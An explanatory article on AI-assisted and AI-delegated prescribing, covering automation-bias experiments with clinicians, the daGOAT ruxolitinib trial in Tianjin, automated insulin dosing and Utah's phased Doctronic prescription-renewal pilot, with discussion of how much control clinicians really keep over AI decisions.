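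But what doctors use AI for may matter more than whether they use it. In the American Medical Association's survey, the most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39 per cent), and only 17 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis. Years of asking AI for summaries may teach a doctor little about whether to trust it with a prescription. LaRocco and colleagues found that prescribers more and less familiar with AI did not clearly differ in how much they wanted safeguards or whom they blamed. But the groups were small, and the study doesn't report whether support for AI prescribing rose with familiarity.

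Sampling is harder to assess. The Chinese doctors answered anonymously on their phones, but a researcher was in the room, and their managers knew who would attend. The planned video also linked AI to China's next five-year plan and possible productivity gains, though it mentioned risk too. Some doctors may have given the answer they thought their hospital wanted. The Americans received an email they could ignore, so those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. LaRocco and colleagues suspect this made their results lean negative.

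In the Chinese data, the share of optimists was similar at all three hospital tiers and had no clear relationship with a province's wealth, so the large number of doctors from top-tier hospitals may not have distorted the results much. The American sample is too small, and too concentrated in one hospital system, to check for this kind of distortion.

The data can't separate the effect of country from that of the questionnaire, because every Chinese respondent answered one questionnaire and every American answered the other. A real difference between the countries is plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite an international survey in which most people in China, India, Brazil and South Africa were willing to trust AI, while people elsewhere were less willing. That survey covered the general public, and doctors may differ.

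Fear of lawsuits could also make American clinicians more cautious. Doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026) of 519 clinicians, 45 per cent were concerned about liability and regulatory uncertainty. Without comparable answers from China, it is impossible to say how much of the gap this fear explains.

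The wish to keep the final decision also appears outside the United States. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee GPs in Germany, most participants said that responsibility for clinical decisions stayed with the physician. Three of them also described cases in which an AI's answer had come close to strongly swaying them, so physicians who want to keep the final decision may not always manage to.

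Researchers could separate these explanations by asking doctors in both countries about the same blood pressure tablet. They would tell half of the doctors, chosen at random, that a clinician signs every renewal, and the other half that nobody does. If doctors in the two countries answered each version similarly, wording would explain most of the gap. If Chinese doctors still accepted the unsigned renewal far more often than American doctors, the researchers would have to look at liability, trust in AI or how they recruited the doctors.

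## What clinicians do when an AI recommends treatment

Clinicians' opinions of AI may be a poor guide to what they do with its advice. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians chose how many doses of an effective drug to give after an AI had wrongly classed some of the patients as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave those patients more doses. Neither their attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was made a detectable difference. Seeing the results didn't correct the mistake, because the physicians also judged the drug to work better in the wrongly classed patients.

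To find out how AI advice changes treatment, researchers have to watch clinicians make decisions.

### Four responses to advice on sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause blood pressure to collapse. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, vasopressor drugs, or both, and they often disagree about how much to give and in what order. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 American intensive care clinicians to treat four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud. They treated one patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learned from past patients which doses were associated with survival.

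The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. Nobody knows the right answer in such cases, so the study measured the AI's influence but not whether it improved care.

Clinicians who saw the AI's advice made the same choice as the AI on both treatments about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen it. By this simple count, the AI made little difference, but the recordings showed more variety in clinicians' behaviour.

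| Response | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 7 | Kept to their own plan in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiating | 12 | Often took part of the advice and changed or delayed the rest, but kept to their own plan in 18 of 36 decisions |
| Considering | 3 | Followed the AI in three of nine decisions and overrode it in six |
| Trusting | 2 | Took at least part of the advice every time |

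In one negotiated decision, the physician changed the timing of the treatment instead of accepting the advice as given. The AI recommended starting fluids and a small dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, at the same time. The physician didn't object to the drug, but said "I would probably start with the fluids" and would add norepinephrine if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours.

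Software that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would probably log this as a rejection, even though the AI may have influenced the plan. The AI hadn't assessed the treatment the physician created, because its estimates applied to fixed doses over four hours. Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four responses to appropriate reliance, since negotiators saw several reasonable next steps, but they add that it may make decisions less consistent.

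The clinicians who ignored the AI may have had good reasons. Participants thought some of its doses looked absurdly small, such as 75 ml of fluid over four hours. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient further, which the AI couldn't do. Seniority didn't explain the pattern, as both clinicians who trusted the AI were senior physicians.

The AI Clinician is from an earlier generation of systems, and the same research group has since studied other ways of presenting advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians in specialist training four complex sepsis cases with various AI displays. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), but not all recommended them. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Only one of the six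 physicians without AI considered them.

The difference is large, although the numbers are small. The physicians rarely accepted advice that contradicted their own assessment, so the AI influenced them mainly by adding an option, and a doctor influenced in this way could honestly say she made the decision herself.

### Stopping a dangerous dose

Neither sepsis study could count errors, because neither had a recommendation known to be wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) invented the recommendations for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, so they knew which were wrong. They put 38 British intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor before seeing the AI's doses. Two of the six recommendations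 were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the AI's dose if it were about to go to the patient automatically. This is the choice a clinician faces under "action unless vetoed".

Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, so about 13 of 76 got through. The figure in the paper's summary is 92 per cent because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Asking would probably have stopped the dose too, if a senior colleague was available. Two junior doctors dropped their objection to an unsafe dose when the nurse argued for the AI's recommendation.

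The physicians also stopped 29 per cent of the safe doses. They changed their own prescription in 46 per cent of cases after seeing the AI's advice.

These were good conditions for catching errors. The physicians had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively, and they had already chosen their own dose. The errors were also deliberately extreme. More physicians would probably miss a moderately wrong dose on a busy night.

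### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), published in *NEJM AI*, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources if they wished. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

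Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

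The difference in reasoning scores has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages apparently cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with a planted error.

Training didn't make the doctors immune. It may have partly protected them, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group.

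The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) planned to treat a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias. But a doctor who notices that ChatGPT's answer is wrong and ignores it still has to solve the case by herself, while a doctor in the other group has a correct answer to look at. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking correct advice rather than from following wrong advice.

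A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who had only the training.

Both trials tested diagnosis, not prescribing. A wrong diagnosis often leads to the wrong drug, but a dose is usually easier to check than a diagnosis because a doctor can compare it with a published range. However, a dose within the normal range can still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

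Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, and among inexperienced radiologists it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

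Clinicians may follow AI recommendations partly because advice from any source influences them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

### Errors that survive sign-off

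Missed errors are easier to count when researchers have planted them, because they know where to look. Nobody has a list of the errors that arise in ordinary practice, and studies of AI drafts more often count the errors clinicians corrected than the ones they missed.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician judged an AI's reviews of 277 patients' medicines. The clinician decided that 206 of the patients had a problem needing action. The AI had flagged all 206, but it had identified every issue correctly for only 121 of them. The clinician found mistakes in its reviews of the other 85.

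The AI's perfect score for flagging patients is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the clinician read its output while judging each case. If both missed a problem, the study would have counted the patient as having none. The researchers acknowledge that this probably inflated agreement between the AI and the clinician.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Suppose the 62-year-old woman has started taking ibuprofen for her back, which can harm the kidneys when combined with her ACE inhibitor. Her doctor could see a wrong dose in the AI's renewal draft, but nothing on the screen would show that the ibuprofen had been left out.

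Clinicians correct details that bear directly on treatment. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compared AI-drafted notes from 200 patient visits with the clinicians' final versions. Orders, such as those for procedures and laboratory tests, were edited most often (40 per cent), and prescriptions were also edited often (27 per cent). The edits show that someone was reading the drafts, but not how many mistakes remained.

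*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots also used AI drafts of patient messages sparingly, nearly always had to edit them, and saved time inconsistently. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, likewise warns that errors in drafts can slow doctors down. Heavy editing shows that clinicians don't simply accept the drafts, but a doctor who rewrites the tone of a message can still leave a wrong instruction in it.

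*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in a real-world trial copied the AI's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few copied errors among many ordinary notes would hardly affect the comparison.

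### Authority in name only

A clinician has formal control over an AI's decision if she has the right to refuse or stop it. She has effective control if she would also notice a bad decision and could change it in time. A hospital can give her formal control by adding an approval button, but her effective control depends on how she works.

If the woman's GP has 60 AI-drafted renewals to approve at the end of the day, spending 20 seconds on each would take 20 minutes. Opening each record to check blood tests, new medicines and recent messages would take two hours, at two minutes per record. Most GPs don't have two spare hours, so they would have to rely on the draft.

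Clinicians don't always defer to AI more often under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. That share was much the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7 per cent understates the risk from bad advice, because the 560 assessments include some where the AI was right.

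The GP's drafts would also be mostly correct. If one in 100 contained a serious error, a GP who read every draft closely would find nothing wrong on many days and might naturally start skimming. Errors were far more common in the experiments. The AI was wrong on three of every ten mammograms in the main set, a third of the sepsis doses and half of the diagnostic cases for one group in Pakistan. Participants may therefore have stayed more alert than a GP would, in which case the experiments underestimate how many errors get through, though nobody yet knows by how much.

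The GP would also start from the AI's finished draft, without an independent view of the case. In contrast, the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study prescribed before they saw the AI's dose, and the pathology experts made their own estimate first. The diuretics result suggests that even showing an option on a screen can change a plan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

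An AI may also affect clinicians' decisions when it gives no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of withholding inaccurate predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Unnecessary treatment returned to the level seen without AI, but clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

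*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, notes that supervised drafting relies on reviewers to catch every critical error. LaRocco and colleagues worry that clinicians will become accountable for AI actions they "cannot meaningfully verify".

A GP who has 20 minutes to review 60 drafts probably has only formal control over them. But approval can still be a useful check, as physicians in Festor and colleagues' study stopped most of the dangerous doses. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a clinician has only formal control, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if the AI were nearly always right.

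### When clinicians reject good advice

People who worry less about automation bias can argue that clinicians also reject correct advice, so more deference would sometimes be better for patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored higher than they did. Perhaps the physicians didn't trust the model or didn't know how to prompt it.

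*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 helped with decisions about treatment and tests. These decisions are closer to prescribing than diagnosis is.

Physicians in Festor and colleagues' study stopped 29 per cent of safe doses, a rate that could lead them to reject many safe recommendations. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 doses and ten are unsafe. At the rates in the study, physicians would stop about eight of the unsafe doses and 287 of the safe ones. They would probably stop fewer safe doses once they knew the AI was reliable, but they might then let more unsafe ones through. Stopping a safe dose isn't always harmful, since the physician's own dose may be just as good.

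Whether more deference helps depends largely on how often the AI is right when it and the clinician disagree. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38, so it made them slightly less accurate overall. The same willingness to switch would have helped with a better AI. The study doesn't report how often the experts kept their own answer when switching would have corrected a mistake.

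Counting cases this way treats every mistake as equally serious. If the GP wrongly rejects the woman's renewal, she can phone the clinic before her tablets run out, but if the GP wrongly approves it while her potassium is rising, nobody may notice the rise until it affects her heart.

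## A transplant drug prescribed by AI unless the physician objects

At a blood disease hospital in Tianjin, China, an AI model has prescribed a drug to transplant patients, with physicians free to overrule it. In the sepsis experiments, no real patient received the AI's doses. Syfrah's *NCT05600855* (2022), a copy of the Tianjin trial's registry record, lists 115 participants. The trial ran from January 2023 to December 2024, and its results appeared in *Nature Communications* in September 2025.

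The model, daGOAT, is a statistical risk calculator, not a chatbot. It estimates how likely a patient is to develop severe acute graft-versus-host disease within the next two weeks.

### The disease and the choice

A transplant of blood stem cells can cure leukaemia and other blood diseases. The donor's cells grow into a new immune system, which sometimes attacks the patient's body. This is called graft-versus-host disease. The acute form usually affects the skin, gut or liver. The risk is higher when donor and patient are only partly matched, as they were in this trial.

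In an earlier study, *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022) examined 584 adults who had partly matched transplants at the hospital between 2012 and 2021. Of these patients, 16 per cent developed severe acute graft-versus-host disease, a leading cause of death after such transplants.

Ruxolitinib, a tablet that can suppress the immune response, may prevent the disease. Doctors already use it as a treatment, and NICE's *Ruxolitinib for treating acute graft versus host disease* (2025) recommends it for patients who respond poorly to steroids. Giving it to everyone in advance would mean treating many patients who didn't need it. The drug can lower blood counts and make infections more likely, and doctors also worry that suppressing the new immune system will let the leukaemia return. Waiting until a patient is ill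 avoids unnecessary treatment, but by then the disease may be hard to control, so someone has to decide who gets the drug early.

### From a daily score to a dose

The model works from the hospital's electronic records. According to Liu's list in a public archive, the data include vital signs, fluid lost through diarrhoea and vomiting, blood counts, blood chemistry, immune cells and markers of inflammation. The adult version used up to 194 measurements that change over time, and 15 facts about the patient, the donor and the transplant. Staff needed less than half an hour a day to extract new data for about 100 patients, most of it from tests the hospital did anyway.

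Each day's risk score is a sum:

risk score = contribution of the transplant facts + contributions of all measurements from the past 14 days

A missing test adds nothing, so the model works for patients who have different tests on different days. A result's contribution also depends on the day, because a blood count that is normal one week after a transplant may be worrying in the fourth week.

The trial's protocol then set treatment by risk group. High-risk patients were to take 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, moderate-risk patients half that dose, and low-risk patients only the usual preventive drugs. Patients on ruxolitinib were to continue until at least day 60 after the transplant and stop after day 100. If their white cell count fell very low, physicians could halve the dose or stop the drug.

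The AI had less authority than the term "AI prescribing" implies. The researchers chose the drug, the doses and the stopping rules, and the AI decided which of three groups each patient belonged to. This resembles a refill protocol, except that no physician could calculate the risk score by hand. The same hospital is now testing the model with another drug, an antibody, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Anti-CD25 rhMAb for aGVHD Prevention in High-Risk Adults Using the daGOAT Model*.

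Doctors can also use a similar prediction and still make the whole decision themselves. CIBMTR's *New tool predicts risk of long-term effects after transplant* describes BIOPREVENT, a calculator that estimates the risk of the chronic form of the disease so that doctors can watch some patients more closely or treat them sooner. If a hospital set a dose for each level of risk, BIOPREVENT would determine the prescription, even though its predictions would be no more accurate.

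### How good the score was before the trial

Liu and colleagues tested daGOAT on past patients, and it was most accurate on day 23 after the transplant. Given one patient who was about to develop severe disease and one who wasn't, the model would score the first higher about 78 per cent of the time. In a separate group of the 65 most recent adults, the figure was 94 per cent, but that group probably had only about ten severe cases, so the 78 per cent figure is more reliable.

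They also compared the highest-scoring sixth of patients with everyone else. Over the next two weeks, the high scorers developed severe disease at about twice the rate of the others in the first test and 18 times the rate in the second.

Suppose 16 of 100 patients will develop severe disease without ruxolitinib. If the lower ratio applied throughout, the 17 patients with the highest scores would include about five of the 16. At the higher ratio, they would include about 11. At the lower ratio, then, most high-risk patients would never have become severely ill even without the drug, and most severe cases would occur among the other patients. That is a good reason to offer a smaller dose to a moderate-risk group as well.

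A quarter of the severe cases in adults had begun by day 24, so a hospital that waits for the model's most accurate score will be too late for some patients. During the first two weeks, simpler models that used only facts about the transplant did better than daGOAT.

### Veto or approval?

Physicians and patients were free to modify or decline the AI's prescriptions, according to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026), a commentary by two of the trial's researchers. Patients signed a consent form before joining the trial.

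Two later papers by the research team describe the physician's role in AI prescribing differently. Shen and colleagues' introductory video for their survey of Chinese doctors shows a prescription that is "executed by default" if the physician reviews it and doesn't veto it. Zhang and colleagues instead propose the pre-filled form that a physician must submit or void. Both papers treat the trial as an example of the kind of AI they describe.

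On the working scale, the first arrangement is action unless vetoed and the second is approval before action. Under the first, a patient whose physician is in surgery or off sick could start ruxolitinib before any physician has reviewed the prescription, unless the software checks for that review first.

There is a fair case for prescribing this drug by default. Half of the severe cases among the adults Liu and colleagues studied began between day 24 and day 39, so an approval form left unread over a long weekend could use up much of the time available for prevention. An unwanted prescription would also be fairly easy to correct. A patient who starts on day 23 and continues to day 60 takes more than 70 doses, and a physician who objects after two days can still prevent nearly all of them.

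The safety of prescribing by default depends on the checks made before the patient takes the first tablet. If the patient developed a serious infection that morning, even a few doses could do harm. A hospital could require a physician's approval for patients with a new fever and let other prescriptions go ahead unless a physician objects.

### A trial without a control group

According to Chen and Gale, most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe. Zhang and colleagues add that compliance was high. Neither paper gives percentages, and "compliance" could mean that physicians accepted the prescriptions, that patients took the tablets, or both.

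The trial's main outcome was severe acute disease within 100 days of the transplant. Researchers also recorded infections, other side effects, relapse and survival. The trial had only one group, so its results can only be compared with those of patients outside it, such as earlier adults, 16 per cent of whom developed severe disease.

Such a comparison can mislead. Transplant care may have improved since 2012. The trial excluded patients who couldn't take ruxolitinib or for whom taking part would be very risky, so its participants may have been healthier than the earlier patients. At the old rate, about 18 of the 115 participants would have been expected to develop severe disease, but chance alone could easily have made the number anywhere from about 11 to 26.

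Ruxolitinib may work well without any AI, so even a large, real fall in severe disease wouldn't show that the AI had chosen the right patients. In *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of Low-Dose Ruxolitinib for Gvhd Prophylaxis*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 206 patients with partly matched donors to two preventive regimens. One group received ruxolitinib in place of another drug, starting the day after the transplant.

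| Outcome | Ruxolitinib for everyone | Standard regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe acute disease by day 100 | 7.8% | 36.9% |
| Death without relapse | 0% | 6.3% |
| Relapse | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Overall survival | 83.7% | 84.2% |

The drug greatly reduced acute disease but didn't improve overall survival. Relapse was more common with the drug, which is what doctors worry about, but the difference could be due to chance. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis*, a meta-analysis of studies of only fair quality, puts the rate of severe acute disease after preventive ruxolitinib at 2.9 per cent. Its patients differed from those in Tianjin, so the figure isn't a target for daGOAT, but it shows that a low rate is possible without a model to select patients.

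The possible advantage of daGOAT is that low-risk patients avoid ruxolitinib and its side effects. To show this, researchers would have to compare patients selected by the model with a group in which everyone got the drug. The team's next trial, described in Syfrah's *NCT07588945* (2026), will not make that comparison. It is a randomised trial with a planned 438 patients, in which the model will predict risk between days 17 and 23 and the control group will get standard prevention without ruxolitinib. If the daGOAT group does better, it could be because the model selected patients well or because the drug helped whoever took it. The main results are due after the end of 2027.

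That trial also won't show whether delegation improves the decision. Testing that would require letting the control group's physicians decide which patients get the same drug. If patients did equally well in both groups, the AI might still be worthwhile because it saved the physicians time.

### What a low veto rate means

A low veto rate alone wouldn't show whether physicians accepted the AI's prescriptions because the prescriptions were good, because automation bias led them to defer to the AI, or because the protocol left them little to disagree about.

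The veto rate alone does not show how often physicians defer to the AI, because it leaves out cases in which they would have chosen differently but did not object. Suppose two hospitals each have four vetoes per 100 prescriptions. At the first, physicians would have chosen differently from the AI in ten cases, so they deferred to it in six. At the second, they would have chosen differently in 40, so they deferred in 36.

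To tell these hospitals apart, researchers would need to know what the physicians would have done without the AI. They could ask each physician to record a choice before seeing the AI's, as Festor and colleagues did with sepsis doses. This takes time, but a hospital could do it for a random tenth of its patients.

Some features of the Tianjin trial would have kept vetoes rare however good the model was. Staff had already excluded the patients for whom taking part looked most dangerous, which removed some cases that physicians would probably have vetoed. Patients who disliked AI prescribing could decline to join. The physicians worked at the hospital that had developed the model, and anyone taking part in a trial has a reason to follow its protocol. Doctors with no connection to the project might object more often.

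It is also hard for physicians to learn when to veto the drug. If a patient takes ruxolitinib and stays well, the drug may have prevented the disease, or the patient may have stayed well without it. Vetoes would usually look right even if physicians made them at random, because on the cautious estimate above, about 12 of the 17 highest-scoring patients would avoid severe disease without the drug.

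Chen and Gale argue that physicians must be competent to evaluate an AI's recommendations, and that the most sophisticated models are therefore safe only when skilled physicians use them. But they also say physicians need AI because nobody can consciously weigh so many variables. They cite an earlier study in which specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to decide on a transplant for breast cancer, but used only three or four. A transplant specialist can't check a score by thinking through the more than 140 measurements behind it.

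The two arguments are compatible if the model estimates risk and the physician checks whether the drug suits the patient. A physician can't easily tell whether a high score is right, but can tell whether ruxolitinib is a bad idea for this patient today, perhaps because of an infection or a new drug that interacts with it. Doctors use laboratory tests similarly, without repeating the chemistry. The veto then protects patients from an unsuitable drug much better than from a wrong prediction. It offers least protection to a patient whom the model wrongly classifies as low-risk, because she gets no prescription and the physician may have nothing to veto.

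### What made this decision easier to delegate

The AI had only three possible answers, all about one drug, so it could not invent a dose or choose an unfamiliar medicine. The decision was more than a yes or no, because a physician could agree that a patient needed ruxolitinib and still prefer the lower dose.

The patients were also monitored unusually closely. They had frequent blood tests, and many were still in hospital, where staff would notice a fever or a falling blood count. Few other patients provide so much data. The 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure, for example, has a cuff at home and a 14-month-old blood test, and a model can't make up for the tests she hasn't had.

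Transplant specialists can also handle the drug's side effects, and they see few enough patients to know each one. A GP with 60 renewals to approve has neither advantage. A high acceptance rate in Tianjin is therefore weak evidence of how well a veto would work in general practice, even though renewing a blood pressure tablet is medically a much simpler decision.

The model may not work as well at other hospitals. Liu and colleagues developed and tested it on patients from one hospital, and its scores depend partly on which tests staff order and when. They called for validation elsewhere.

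### Insulin doses within limits set in advance

Automated insulin delivery software makes far more decisions, and nobody approves or vetoes each one. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need doses of it, and the right amount changes with food, exercise, sleep and illness. Their blood sugar rises if they get too little, and they can become confused or unconscious if they get too much.

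In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm predicts where the level is heading and calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump then delivers more, less or none. The algorithm can therefore adjust the dose 288 times a day, so a clinician who had to approve every adjustment for 100 patients could face 28,800 decisions daily.

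The clinician exercises authority beforehand by choosing settings with the patient. Depending on the system, these include a target glucose level, the usual background rate of insulin, the amount needed for a given quantity of carbohydrate and a maximum dose. The algorithm works within those settings. At the next appointment, the clinician reviews weeks of glucose readings and changes the settings if necessary. This is closest to action with escalation only, except that the alarms usually go to the patient or family, who must deal with a blocked tube or a falling glucose level themselves.

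| | Transplant drug | Automated insulin |
|---|---|---|
| What people set in advance | Drug, doses and stopping rules | Target, insulin settings and maximum dose |
| What the software decides | The patient's risk group | The next small dose of insulin |
| Who can intervene | Physician or patient | Patient at any time; clinician by changing settings |
| When a mistake shows | After days or weeks, if at all | Usually within hours |

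Automated insulin dosing works mainly because feedback is fast. If the algorithm gives slightly too much insulin, the sensor soon shows glucose falling and the pump can stop. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, but the patient can eat something sweet. daGOAT's decisions get no such correction, because the only feedback is whether the patient develops severe disease.

If a limit set in advance is wrong, it affects every dose until someone notices. A patient who starts steroids may suddenly need much more insulin than the maximum allows. A sensor that reads too high can lead the algorithm to give too much insulin without exceeding any limit. Clinicians don't always set many limits. The iLet, a system cleared in the United States in 2023, starts from the patient's body weight and learns the doses from there, so the clinician controls fewer settings and can get fewer wrong.

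Exercise still requires the patient's input. A long run can lower glucose for hours, and insulin delivered before the run is still working by the end of it. Many systems therefore have an exercise mode that raises the glucose target, which the patient often has to switch on an hour or more before starting. The algorithm detects falling glucose, but it has no information about a planned run unless the patient enters it.

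## Utah's AI prescription pilots

In Utah, an AI renews prescriptions within limits that state officials agreed with Doctronic, a company that runs an online health assistant and a video clinic. The doctor who first prescribed the drug has no part in the arrangement, whereas an insulin pump works within settings that the patient's own clinician chose. The renewal service covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI take part legally in renewal decisions.

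In practice, the AI has had less authority than the announcement suggested. In the summer of 2026, about half a year later, Doctronic's doctors were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed permission. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product, if the field's regulator agrees. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic signed a contract with the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). The contract lets the AI authorise renewals, and the division promises not to pursue them as unlawful conduct. Renewals began that December, according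 to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the programme in January.

### How a patient gets a renewal

According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), the patient confirms that she is in Utah, enters the drug she wants, picks a pharmacy, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4. Under the agreement, she also photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software compares the name on it with the name on her ID. The software then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.

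Next, the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, new symptoms, recent changes in health, and whether the patient's blood tests are up to date. If the guidelines support a renewal, the AI authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

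The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as a strong opioid. It may renew only the drugs on an agreed list, and only a limited number of times before the patient must see a Utah-licensed clinician in person or by video. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs.

The original list has 192 entries, including vitamins and antihistamines but also antidepressants, contraceptives, steroids and drugs that prevent blood clots. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

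The 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure could use the service if she lived in Utah, because the list includes lisinopril and several other ACE inhibitors. When the AI asked about blood tests, she might say she had had one, without realising that a 14-month-old test is rather out of date. She could mention her ibuprofen when it asked about other medicines. If she forgot, the prescription database probably wouldn't show it, since she could have bought it at a supermarket.

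### Three phases and a changed count

The agreement gives the AI more authority in stages.

| Phase | Patients, in the original agreement | When a doctor checks | Step on the working scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy | Approval before action |
| Two | The next 1,000 | After each renewal has gone | Review afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | Each month, for 5 to 10 per cent of renewals | Action with escalation only |

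In all three phases, the AI must also pass cases to a doctor when they are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information.

Each medication group now moves to phase two separately, once 250 prescriptions within that group have been filled, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before the state changed the rule, the original agreement set the count at 250 patients in total, although the legal news site Mondaq reported it as 250 renewals for each drug class.

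The change could make phase one much longer. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and eye drugs. If the state's medication groups match these classes, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals, 250 in each class, before the whole list reaches phase two. Blood pressure drugs would probably reach phase two early because so many people take them, while less common drugs would stay under full review. That seems sensible, however much 250 cases can prove, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how well the AI would handle antidepressants.

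A group doesn't advance automatically at 250. Doctronic must also meet performance benchmarks, and the state must approve the move.

Sources differ on how much checking phase two will involve. Under the agreement, doctors would review the cases of all of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent, which would make phase two almost the same as phase three.

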